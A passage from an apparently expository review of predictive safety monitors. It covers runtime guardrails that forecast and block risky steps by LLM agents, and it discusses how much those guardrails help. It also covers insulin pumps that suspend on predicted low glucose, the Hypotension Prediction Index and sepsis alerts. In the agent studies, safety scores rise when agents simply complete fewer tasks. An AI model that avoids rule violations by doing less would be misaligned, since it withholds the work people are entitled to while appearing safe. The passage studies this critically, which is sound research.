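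With a threshold of 0.9 and a three-step horizon, the monitor does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and intervenes as soon as the robot leaves. With a ten-step horizon, the probability from the attended state falls to 0.89, so the monitor would intervene even while the robot is at the stove. With no limit on the horizon, the probability is zero, because this chain has no state in which the cooking is finished.

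The example also shows the method's main weakness. The monitor treats a robot that left ten seconds ago and one that left nine minutes ago as being in the same state, so it gives both an 86% chance of staying safe. Splitting that state by how long the robot has been away would fix this but require more data. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each task, but by their own analysis a formal guarantee needs at least 185.

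They tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it choose again:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, threshold 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

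The agent completed about as many tasks when it was warned as when it was stopped at the lowest threshold, but warnings resulted in half as many unsafe runs. Stopping at the highest threshold cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so much of the drop in unsafe runs came from the agent doing less.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on simulated driving software that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor gave as much as 38.7 seconds of warning but also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave 0.01 to 15.8 seconds of warning, depending on the scenario.

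Dhodapkar and Pishori applied a similar method to agents doing simulated office work. Their monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6%, with false alarms in 38.2%. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised detection to only 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

However, the monitor's input also included the type of task, which alone could explain its accuracy. Violations occurred in all the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs, but in at most 4% of the runs of each other type. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The labels were also biased in the monitor's favour because they came mostly from the same rules that define its states.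 Those rules can't detect whether an agent removed the private data before sending an email.

### How much the forecast contributes

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the contribution of prediction more directly. In the study, a language model forecast the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. In one version the agent could choose to consult the forecast, and in another the forecast could block the action.

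On digital office tasks, optional forecasts made two of the four agents less safe and two slightly safer. Forecasts that could block actions raised the safety scores of all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the blocking version increased the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful for one agent, from 20% to 33%, but reduced it for the other three. Agents with the blocking version also processed about six times as much text as agents without forecasts on the office tasks, and three times as much on the household tasks.

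The researchers then altered the forecasts for one of the agents on the office tasks. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text, while keeping the decision to allow or block, raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Reversing the forecasts, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky, raised the safety score from 85.1 to 90.1. But task completion fell to 13.7 out of 100, and an agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are good unless the agent also completes its tasks.

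A more accurate forecast of the next step might not help either. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the actual results of trying each action in a copy of the environment, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as before. Predictions of later steps were less reliable, and several models missed many more of the risky actions beyond the first step.

Simulations by Picano and Niyato suggest when a longer horizon might be worthwhile. Their planner chose a chatbot's replies by forecasting how they would affect the user's dependence on the chatbot. When it looked two turns ahead, 2.7% of simulated users reached the harmful stage. A simple filter that used only the latest message to estimate the risk at the next turn had the same result, with about equally helpful replies. Looking seven turns ahead reduced harm to 0.2% but made the replies less helpful. The longer horizon was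 more useful when protective replies had less effect, because the chatbot then had to act before the user became too attached. These results depend on invented users. Picano and Niyato found no published figure for how often a neutral reply increases dependence, so they set it at 6% before adjusting for each type of user.

### Tests with real people

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a predictive guardrail for a language model with real patients or drivers as its users. The closest is a small laboratory experiment in *GuardAD* (2026), in which a pedestrian rushed in front of a simulated car. An experienced driver hit the pedestrian in 7 of 20 trials, a language model driving the car in 13, and the same model with a guardrail in 8. The human driver was only a comparison and received no advice. With so few trials, the difference between 13 and 8 could be due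 to chance.

*Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) uses fixed rules and another language model to score the warnings that language models write for drivers. It doesn't test how drivers respond, so a message can score well and still distract a tired driver. *Beyond Her* (2026) studied real users of companion chatbots, recruited in Australia, and found that the risks depended on the user's vulnerability, the role they gave the chatbot and how they interacted with it. It recommends safeguards that follow the whole course of the relationship, but it didn't test any.

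## Healthcare evidence: insulin pumps that act on predicted low glucose

Unlike most of the monitors described so far, predictive insulin pumps have been tested in randomised trials in which patients wore them at home. The pumps matter most at night. *Severe Hypoglycemia* (Urakami, 2020) reports that low glucose is less likely to wake people with type 1 diabetes than healthy people, and that patients and their families miss about half of children's night-time lows. A low that goes unnoticed for more than two to four hours can cause a seizure. An alarm doesn't help a patient who sleeps through it, so the pump needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the patient.

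### When the pump stops and restarts

Predictive low-glucose suspension stops the pump's background insulin when the patient's forecast glucose comes close to a limit.

Tandem's Basal-IQ uses a very simple forecast. According to *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, it fits a straight line to the sensor readings and extends it 30 minutes ahead. The pump suspends insulin if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or the current reading is below 70. It resumes delivery as soon as glucose starts to rise, but each suspension lasts at least 5 minutes and at most 2 hours.

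According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G suspends insulin delivery when the current glucose reading is less than 70 mg/dL above a low limit chosen by the user and the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is within 20 mg/dL of that limit. If the user does nothing, delivery resumes within two hours. Pumps need this cap because a long suspension can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body has too little insulin.

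Suppose a sleeping patient's glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, and three readings five minutes apart are 118, 113 and 108. The straight-line forecasts for 30 minutes after each reading are 88, 83 and 78. Basal-IQ suspends insulin at 108, the first reading with a forecast below 80. If glucose kept falling at the same rate, a reactive pump with a limit of 70 would suspend insulin 38 minutes later.

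A 640G with a limit of 60 mg/dL would also stop insulin at 108. With a limit of 70, it would stop at 118, ten minutes earlier, so the user's choice of limit can matter as much as the forecasting method. The two pumps differ more when glucose falls steeply from a higher level. At 150 mg/dL and falling by 2.5 a minute, the forecast is 75, and Basal-IQ stops insulin at once. The 640G with a limit of 60 does not stop it until the reading drops below 130, eight minutes later.

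Neither rule includes an uncertainty band around the forecast. Basal-IQ acts on a forecast of 80 mg/dL rather than 70, which amounts to a safety margin of 10 mg/dL whether the patient's glucose has been steady or erratic.

### What stopping the insulin can achieve

In the example, the predictive pump withholds 38 minutes of background insulin that a reactive pump would have delivered. At a background rate of 0.8 units an hour, that is about 0.5 units. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 45 mg/dL, the earlier stop eventually leaves glucose about 23 mg/dL higher than the reactive pump would.

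Most of that difference comes late, however. Pinnaro and Tansey (2021), in *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*, report that rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 15 to 20 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. Withholding a dose therefore has little effect on glucose in the next half hour. Predictive suspension should work best against slow declines caused by too much background insulin, and worst against fast declines with another cause.

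In *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy*, Abraham, de Bock and colleagues (2015) tested a pump system that stopped insulin when it predicted a glucose level of about 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. They deliberately lowered people's glucose in three ways. Each person took part on two days, once with predictive suspension and once without.

| Cause of the low | Average lowest glucose, prediction off | Average lowest glucose, prediction on | p-value |
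|---|---|---|---|
| Background insulin raised overnight | 49 mg/dL | 70 mg/dL | 0.05 |
| Extra dose of insulin | 60 mg/dL | 67 mg/dL | 0.003 |
| 30 to 60 minutes of moderate exercise | 61 mg/dL | 63 mg/dL | 0.27 |

Suspension had the largest effect when background insulin was causing the low glucose, although only six people did that test. After an extra dose, the pump could not remove insulin already under the skin, and the average lowest glucose was still below 70 mg/dL. Suspension showed no clear benefit in the exercise test, where the system suspended insulin for only 9 of the 13 people. The researchers stopped monitoring once glucose reached 50 mg/dL or the person had symptoms, so the results may understate how low glucose would have gone without the system.

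A single suspension typically has a modest effect. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* followed ten people and examined 52 suspensions during which nobody needed to eat extra carbohydrate. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average. Among those of at least 20 minutes with a clear turning point, glucose then rose by an average of 23 mg/dL. Half of the 52 happened overnight, when the researchers had raised the background insulin, so the figures may not apply to ordinary use. None of the 52 led to low glucose, but the sample excludes occasions when suspension was not enough and the person had to eat.

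### The randomised trials

The main trial of Basal-IQ is PROLOG, which Tandem funded. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* (Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a systematic review. During the trial, which lasted about six weeks, 103 people aged six or over used a pump and sensor with and without predictive suspension. They spent significantly less time with glucose below 70 mg/dL when predictive suspension was on.

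Trials of the 640G lasted longer. *Reduction in hypoglycemia* (2018) describes a six-month trial with 154 children and adolescents. The researchers assigned 80 to the 640G with predictive suspension and 74 to a pump and sensor without that feature. Jacobsen and colleagues list a significant reduction in low glucose for this trial too.

*Efficacy and safety of suspend-before-low insulin pump technology in hypoglycaemia-prone adults* (Bosi, Choudhary and colleagues, 2019) reports the SMILE study. It recruited 153 adults who had recently had a severe low (one that required another person's help) or who had trouble noticing lows. For six months, 76 of them used the 640G with its sensor and predictive suspension, while the other 77 used the same pump without a continuous sensor and measured their own glucose.

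The group with predictive suspension averaged 1.1 episodes a week at or below 55 mg/dL, compared with 4.1 in the control group. It had 3 severe lows in total, compared with 18 in the control group. There was no obvious trade-off, since seven people in each group had high glucose recorded as an adverse event and nobody had ketoacidosis.

SMILE is good evidence that the whole system protects people at high risk, but it can't show how much the forecast contributed, because the control group had no sensor alarms, no glucose trend and no automatic suspension. Jacobsen and colleagues found that continuous sensors on their own usually reduce low glucose, so some of the benefit probably came from the sensor.

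Bosi and colleagues recorded hypoglycaemia as an adverse event in ten people in the control group and four in the other group. If those figures include everyone who had a severe low, at most ten people had all 18 of the control group's severe lows, and the difference between the groups depends on a small number of patients.

Few trials could have detected a change in severe lows. Urakami cites several groups of children, followed until around 2012, who had 4 to 8 severe lows per 100 people per year. At a rate of 6, the expected number of severe lows would be less than one in the whole PROLOG trial and about five in the six-month trial with young people. SMILE's control group had the equivalent of 47 per 100 people per year because the trial selected people at high risk. Most trials measure time below a glucose limit instead because severe lows are so rare.

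*Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* (Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) examined who benefited most in SMILE. In its model, someone who began with four episodes a week below 54 mg/dL would drop to about one, while someone who began with one a week would drop to about 0.4, a much smaller absolute reduction.

Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, because people who have an unusually bad fortnight tend to have a better one later, whatever device they use. Habteab and colleagues saw this in the control group, where people with many lows at the start improved and people with few got worse, with no change overall. Their figures suggest regression to the mean could explain roughly half of the relationship between starting level and improvement. It can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the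 trial assigned people at random.

*Intermittent Scanning Glucose Monitoring or Predicted Low Suspend Pump Treatment* reports a less favourable result. In this randomised crossover study, each child used both the 640G's predictive suspension and a pump with a separate sensor that gives a reading only when scanned. The children spent 1.4% of the time below 54 mg/dL with predictive suspension and 2.3% with the scanned sensor, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). In more than a third of the measurements, the child spent no time below 54 mg/dL, which left little room for improvement. One child spent 25% of the time below that level with the scanned sensor and none with predictive suspension.

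### The whole body of trials

Jacobsen and colleagues searched for studies published between 2012 and September 2022 and found 11 on insulin suspension, 10 of them randomised, with 1,130 participants. They grouped reactive and predictive suspension together. Low glucose improved significantly in all of the main trials that measured it as their primary outcome.

The 11 reports cover only eight separate studies, because three are secondary analyses. The total of 1,130 participants also seems to include 81 children twice, once in the main report of a trial and once in a later analysis of 127 participants. Counting them once gives a total of about 1,050.

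Device manufacturers funded five of the 11 studies and gave equipment or other support to three more. Only the two reports from one North American trial list no funders other than public bodies and charities. Jacobsen and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in five of the 11 studies for how they generated the random assignment, and in three for how they concealed it. Patients and doctors generally know which pump the patient is using, and patients who trust the pump may eat or dose differently. A sensor records glucose automatically, which limits how much expectations can distort the measurement itself.

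High glucose is the expected side effect, since each suspension withholds insulin. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* found that Medtronic's reactive suspension reduced low glucose but slightly increased high glucose. An earlier review, *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, raised the concern that a false low reading might stop insulin unnecessarily, but reported only mild rebounds after suspensions. SMILE found no sign that predictive suspension makes high glucose worse, even though it acts on more occasions than reactive suspension.

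### What prediction adds to suspension

None of the suspension trials in the review by Jacobsen and colleagues compared predictive suspension with reactive suspension. Most compared one or the other with a pump and sensor that never suspended insulin. Reactive suspension also did well in that comparison, significantly reducing low glucose according to Jacobsen and colleagues in a manufacturer-sponsored trial that NEJM Journal Watch describes as including 247 experienced pump users. The trials therefore show that automatic suspension works, but not that it has to be predictive.

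The most useful comparison comes from routine care in the UK. Choudhary, de Portu and colleagues (2019), in *Use of sensor-integrated pump therapy to reduce hypoglycaemia*, analysed data that 920 users of Medtronic pumps had uploaded. Some of them had changed from one type of suspension to another, and medwireNews gives the change in their monthly number of lows:

| Change | People | Fall in episodes at or below 54 mg/dL |
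|---|---|---|
| No suspension → reactive | 31 | 37% |
| Reactive → predictive | 139 | 18% |
| No suspension → predictive | 55 | 49% |

These figures are consistent. A 37% fall followed by an 18% fall leaves 0.63 × 0.82 ≈ 52% of the original episodes. That is a total fall of 48%, close to the 49% among people who went straight to predictive suspension. By this estimate, about three-quarters of the benefit came from suspending insulin at all and about a quarter from suspending it earlier.

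Prediction made even less difference to the time spent at or below 54 mg/dL. For adults, the median was 0.9% without suspension, 0.3% with reactive suspension and 0.2% with predictive suspension. The difference between reactive and predictive suspension is less than a minute and a half a day. For children, the median was 0.3% with either type. However, these figures compare different people, and medians show little about the patients with the most lows, who have the most to gain.

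The UK users were not randomly assigned to a type of suspension. A patient who switched after a bad month might have improved anyway, through regression to the mean. Predictive suspension also came with a newer pump, so some who switched probably got new equipment at the same time. Some of the researchers, including de Portu, worked for Medtronic. Pinnaro and Tansey also conclude that predictive suspension reduces time below 70 mg/dL more than reactive suspension does. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

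### Alerts that leave the action to the patient

Some sensors use a forecast only to warn the patient. Dexcom's G6 sounds an alert when it predicts a level of 55 mg/dL or lower within 20 minutes. Puhr and colleagues compared 1,424 people's glucose in the 30 days before and after they moved to it from the G5, which had only the ordinary alert at a fixed level:

| Share of time | Ordinary alert at 70: G5 → G6 | Ordinary alert at 80: G5 → G6 |
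|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | 1.0% → 0.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 3.7% → 3.0% | 2.3% → 2.0% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 35.2% → 34.0% | 40.2% → 39.4% |
| Above 250 mg/dL | 12.6% → 11.1% | 14.4% → 13.0% |

Time below 54 mg/dL fell by about six minutes a day for people with the ordinary alert set at 70, and by three minutes for those with it at 80. The predictive alert sounded less than once a day on average, and more than 97% of users left it on. Puhr and colleagues take this as a sign that people found it useful. They do not report how often an alert was followed by a low, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

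The study had no control group, and the whole device changed, not only the alert. Time above 250 mg/dL also fell, although a low-glucose alert cannot directly lower high glucose. Puhr and colleagues suggest that people with fewer lows ate less sugar to correct them. Alternatively, the new sensor may have changed people's habits in other ways. Puhr and colleagues also excluded anyone who had switched off the predictive alert or changed the level of their ordinary alert during the study. All six authors worked for Dexcom.

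The table also allows a rough comparison between a forecast and a plain safety margin. On the old sensor, people with the ordinary alert set at 80 spent 0.6% of the time below 54. Those with the alert at 70 reached 0.6% only after they got the predictive alert. People with the alert at 80 also spent more time above 180, 40% against 34%. The forecast may therefore give similar protection with less high glucose, but people chose their own settings, and those who chose 80 may have differed in other ways.

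### Pumps that can also raise the dose

Automated insulin delivery goes further than suspension because the pump can also give more insulin when it predicts high glucose. Pinnaro and Tansey describe how Tandem's Control-IQ adjusts the background insulin rate to keep glucose between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, and stops insulin if the current reading or the 30-minute forecast is below 70. If the 30-minute forecast is above 180, the pump can give an extra dose equal to 60% of what it calculates would bring glucose down to 110. It can do this at most once an hour and never in sleep mode.

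A wrong forecast is more dangerous when the pump can add insulin, because a needless dose may make the patient's glucose drop too low, whereas a needless suspension makes it run high for a while.

Suppose the forecast is 200 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 45 mg/dL. The full correction to 110 would be 2 units, and the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units. If the sensor reads 40 too high and glucose is actually heading for 160, 1.2 units would lower it to 106, while the full 2 units would lower it to 70. The reduced dose therefore leaves a safety margin for forecast errors.

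Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested Control-IQ against a pump and sensor without it. A US government institute funded the trial, and Jacobsen and colleagues list 168 participants. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* gives the results:

| | Control-IQ, before → during | Pump and sensor, before → during |
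|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61% → 71% | No change |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.6% → 1.6% | 2.9% → 2.3% |

*Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology* reports an adjusted gain of 11 percentage points in time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, or more than two and a half hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by 29 minutes a day with Control-IQ and by 9 minutes without it, but the Control-IQ group started with more low glucose and so had more room to improve.

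This benefit is much larger than any effect suspension has had on time in range. In the UK data, median time in range did not differ significantly between people with no suspension, reactive suspension and predictive suspension. A pump that can only stop insulin cannot treat high glucose, which takes up far more of most patients' day than low glucose does.

A crossover trial supports this explanation. Skyscape's *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* (2021) summarises the trial, which compared a pump with predictive suspension to a Medtronic pump that also gives correction doses. Glucose control was significantly better with the correction doses, and lowering that pump's glucose target increased time in range without causing more lows. Both systems used predictions, so the difference came mainly from the actions each pump could take in response.

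Jacobsen and colleagues found 18 main reports on automated delivery with 1,752 participants, and most of the studies lasted three to six months. Evidence from everyday use covers longer periods but usually lacks a control group. For example, Pinnaro and Tansey cite interim results from 873 users of the open-source system Loop, whose time in range rose from 67% to 73%. These users were doing better at the start than many trial participants, and people who build their own system are unlikely to be typical patients.

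### Meals, exercise and faulty equipment

These systems are called "hybrid" because the patient still has to enter meals into the pump. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, glucose rose too much after meals in early studies of fully automatic control. A forecast based on sensor readings can't detect a meal until glucose starts to climb, and the insulin then takes one to two hours to peak.

Suppose the forecast of 200 mg/dL in the example above came from a meal that the patient forgot to enter, and the meal needed 6 units of insulin. Control-IQ's extra dose of 1.2 units would cover a fifth of that, and the pump could not give another extra dose for an hour. It would also raise the background rate, but the patient would still have much less insulin than the meal needed. A better forecast of the next 30 minutes would help only a little, because the patient ideally needs the insulin before eating.

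Exercise causes the opposite problem. Abraham and colleagues found that glucose can fall faster than suspending insulin can counteract. Manufacturers therefore ask patients to change a pump setting for exercise. Control-IQ has an exercise mode, and users of Medtronic's 670G can raise its glucose target from 120 to 150 mg/dL. In both cases the user predicts the exercise, which the sensor can't do. Pinnaro and Tansey also describe an experimental system that recommends carbohydrate to the user, and that kept glucose in range after heavy exercise even when the user hadn't announced it. Eating carbohydrate still works when stopping insulin is no longer enough, but the user has to be awake and follow the recommendation.

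Automation also protects people only while it is running. In everyday use, the share of time people kept the 670G in automatic mode declined significantly over the first year, mainly because of sensor problems. With Control-IQ, the median share of time in automatic mode was still over 90% after a year. A trial covering a few months of supervised use may therefore overstate the long-term benefit of a system that patients find troublesome.

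The pump calculates its forecast from the sensor's readings, so the forecast does not protect the patient from a sensor fault. The pump may withhold insulin that the patient needs if the sensor reads too low, and it may miss a real low or give an extra dose if the sensor reads too high.

Other faults can stop insulin from reaching the patient. JDRF's *Closed loop ‘artificial pancreas’ insulin delivery system offers better glucose control* describes a trial of automated delivery in which nobody had severe low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis because the infusion set failed. The infusion set is the tube and small needle or catheter that carry insulin under the skin. When it fails, the pump can correctly predict high glucose and try to deliver more insulin, but the insulin won't reach the patient until someone notices the fault and replaces the set.

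## Healthcare evidence: warnings to clinicians about predicted deterioration

An insulin pump can act on its own forecast, but most hospital monitors that forecast a patient's decline only warn staff. The patient benefits only if the forecast is right, the alert comes early enough, someone acts on it and the treatment works. Suppose a monitor forecasts 80% of dangerous declines, 90% of those alerts come in time, staff act on half of them, and treatment prevents harm in a quarter of those patients. The monitor then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 9% of the harm. Forecasting every decline would raise this only to 11%, while responding to every timely alert would double it to 18%.

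### The Hypotension Prediction Index

During surgery, anaesthetists generally try to keep mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, above 65 mmHg. Patients whose pressure falls below that level have higher rates of kidney injury, heart damage and death afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn of such a fall.

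A catheter in an artery or a cuff on the finger records blood pressure continuously. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, the software extracts 23 features from the pressure wave. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, turns them into a score from 0 to 100. The monitor sounds an alert at 85 and, if the score stays there for 40 seconds, displays a message suggesting treatment.

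The first published results, in *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, were a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% at 15 minutes before an event. But the index's developers had defined hypotension as a pressure below 65 and normal pressure as one above 75, and left out the range in between.

That gap made the task too easy. The data could include a reading of 70 only if the patient was about to have low pressure, so the software could learn that low pressure always follows a reading of 70. In a real operation, pressure can stay at 70 for a while and then recover. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* calls the result a "mirror effect" and cites a study of 100 patients in which the correlation between the index and the current pressure was 0.99.

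*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with a simple blood pressure alarm in 100 patients. An alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. The two were almost identical at predicting low blood pressure within five minutes, and both did better than extending the recent trend in a straight line.

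Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, made a similar comparison with 91 patients and 448 episodes of low pressure:

| Alert | Average warning | Alerts followed by low pressure | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more | 2.4 min | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 56% | 1.1% |
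| Pressure below 72 | 2.2 min | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | No difference from the index | 50% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from waiting 40 seconds, which works almost as well for the pressure alarm. An alarm at 72 mmHg is a reactive monitor with a safety margin of 7 mmHg. The insulin studies did not compare their forecasts with a monitor of this kind, and here the forecast added little. The average warning time was also under three minutes, compared with 15 minutes in the original results.

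Rellum and colleagues also defend the index. The same score occurred at a range of pressures, which could mean that the software also responds to the shape of the wave. A high correlation also doesn't prove that two signals are interchangeable, because one could still change a minute before the other. That objection is fair, but if the index had changed usefully earlier than the pressure, it would have given a longer warning, and it didn't. They also make the more practical point that current monitors don't offer a 40-second pressure alarm, and nobody has tested one in a trial.

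### Minutes of low pressure and harm to patients

In small randomised trials, patients spent much less time with low blood pressure when their anaesthetists used the index. In the HYPE trial of 60 patients, the median time was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes with standard care. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a pilot trial in face, ear, nose and throat surgery, reported 7 minutes with the index and 46 minutes without it.

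These trials tested the forecast together with other changes in care. In the pilot, the anaesthetists using the index also had a treatment plan based on advanced measurements of blood flow, and those in the control group couldn't see these measurements. Some of the reduction in low blood pressure may also come from more treatment. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, found less low blood pressure with the index but also more high blood pressure and higher doses of phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

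The largest trial looked at harm instead. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomly assigned patients at 28 hospitals to care guided by the index or to each hospital's usual care, and analysed 917 of them:

| | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% |
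| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Given drugs to support blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |

Only the difference in drugs was statistically significant. This suggests that staff responded to the alerts, so inattention probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit. All the hospitals already had experience with the index. The manufacturer had no part in the trial, although it had paid several of the researchers for other work.

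The trial's results don't rule out a modest benefit, since they are compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in moderate or severe kidney injury to a 49% increase. Reliably detecting a reduction of one-fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%, would require about 9,400 patients. The researchers didn't record blood pressure during the operations, so nobody knows whether the index reduced low blood pressure.

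This leaves a gap in the combined evidence. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Using the index reduced time with low blood pressure by about 20 minutes per operation but had no significant effect on kidney injury, complications, deaths or length of stay. The 20-minute figure comes from seven small trials with 617 patients in total, while 70% of the patients in the analysis of harm come from the 28-hospital trial. The researchers rated the risk of bias in the blood pressure results as high because staff knew each patient's group.

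Two other small trials had mixed results. *Year in Review 2025* describes one in lung surgery, where using the index reduced low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 patients in the index group had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the control group. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* studied 96 women having caesarean sections and found less low blood pressure and significantly less nausea and vomiting with the index. Patients notice that benefit, though a blood pressure alarm might have provided it too.

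Low blood pressure may be partly a sign of a patient's frailty rather than the cause of later harm, in which case preventing it would achieve less than the statistics suggest. The PRETREAT trial, reported in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), supports this explanation. Anaesthetists estimated each patient's risk of low pressure without using the index, then aimed for at least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg depending on that risk. The control group received usual care. The researchers stopped the trial early, after 3,247 patients, because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Six months later, average disability was 17.7 points out of 100 with the higher targets and 18.2 with usual care. The smallest difference that matters to patients is 5 points, so this result rules out a meaningful effect on disability.

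An editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) concludes that using drugs to reach higher blood pressure targets doesn't improve important outcomes. But Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite an earlier trial, INPRESS, in which targets tailored to each patient reduced organ damage after abdominal surgery. How staff treat low blood pressure may therefore matter more than how early they learn of it.

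### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, so many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and alerts staff to likely cases.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has the most encouraging results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In studies elsewhere of alert criteria like those of the system TREWS replaced, fewer than 20% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

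TREWS is less predictive than its name suggests. At clinicians' request, the version described in that paper sends an alert only after a patient shows a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably makes its alerts more accurate but later.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of a widely used electronic health records system and was first released in 2018. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites an external test in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One of its inputs was whether the patient was already receiving antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians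 suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model detected 60% of cases:

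| | TREWS | Epic, first version | Epic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 82% | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Flagged patients or alerts without confirmed sepsis | 62% | 88% | 74–87% |
| Median lead time | – | – | 1.9–10.3 hours |
| Evidence on deaths | 3.3 points lower with a prompt response | – | Not studied |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Clinicians who had seen the TREWS alert judged whether it was right, and the 62% leaves out the alerts they never evaluated. Wong and colleagues applied fixed criteria to the records. At the same 60% detection rate, they found that 86–93% of the patients flagged by Epic's first version didn't have sepsis, so the new version is clearly better.

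Across health systems, the second version's first alert in the cases it caught came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to check for sepsis). But the 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model would have warned about only 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

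The false-alarm rate also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of alerts were correct. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions without making any single alert more reliable.

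### Comparing fast and slow responses

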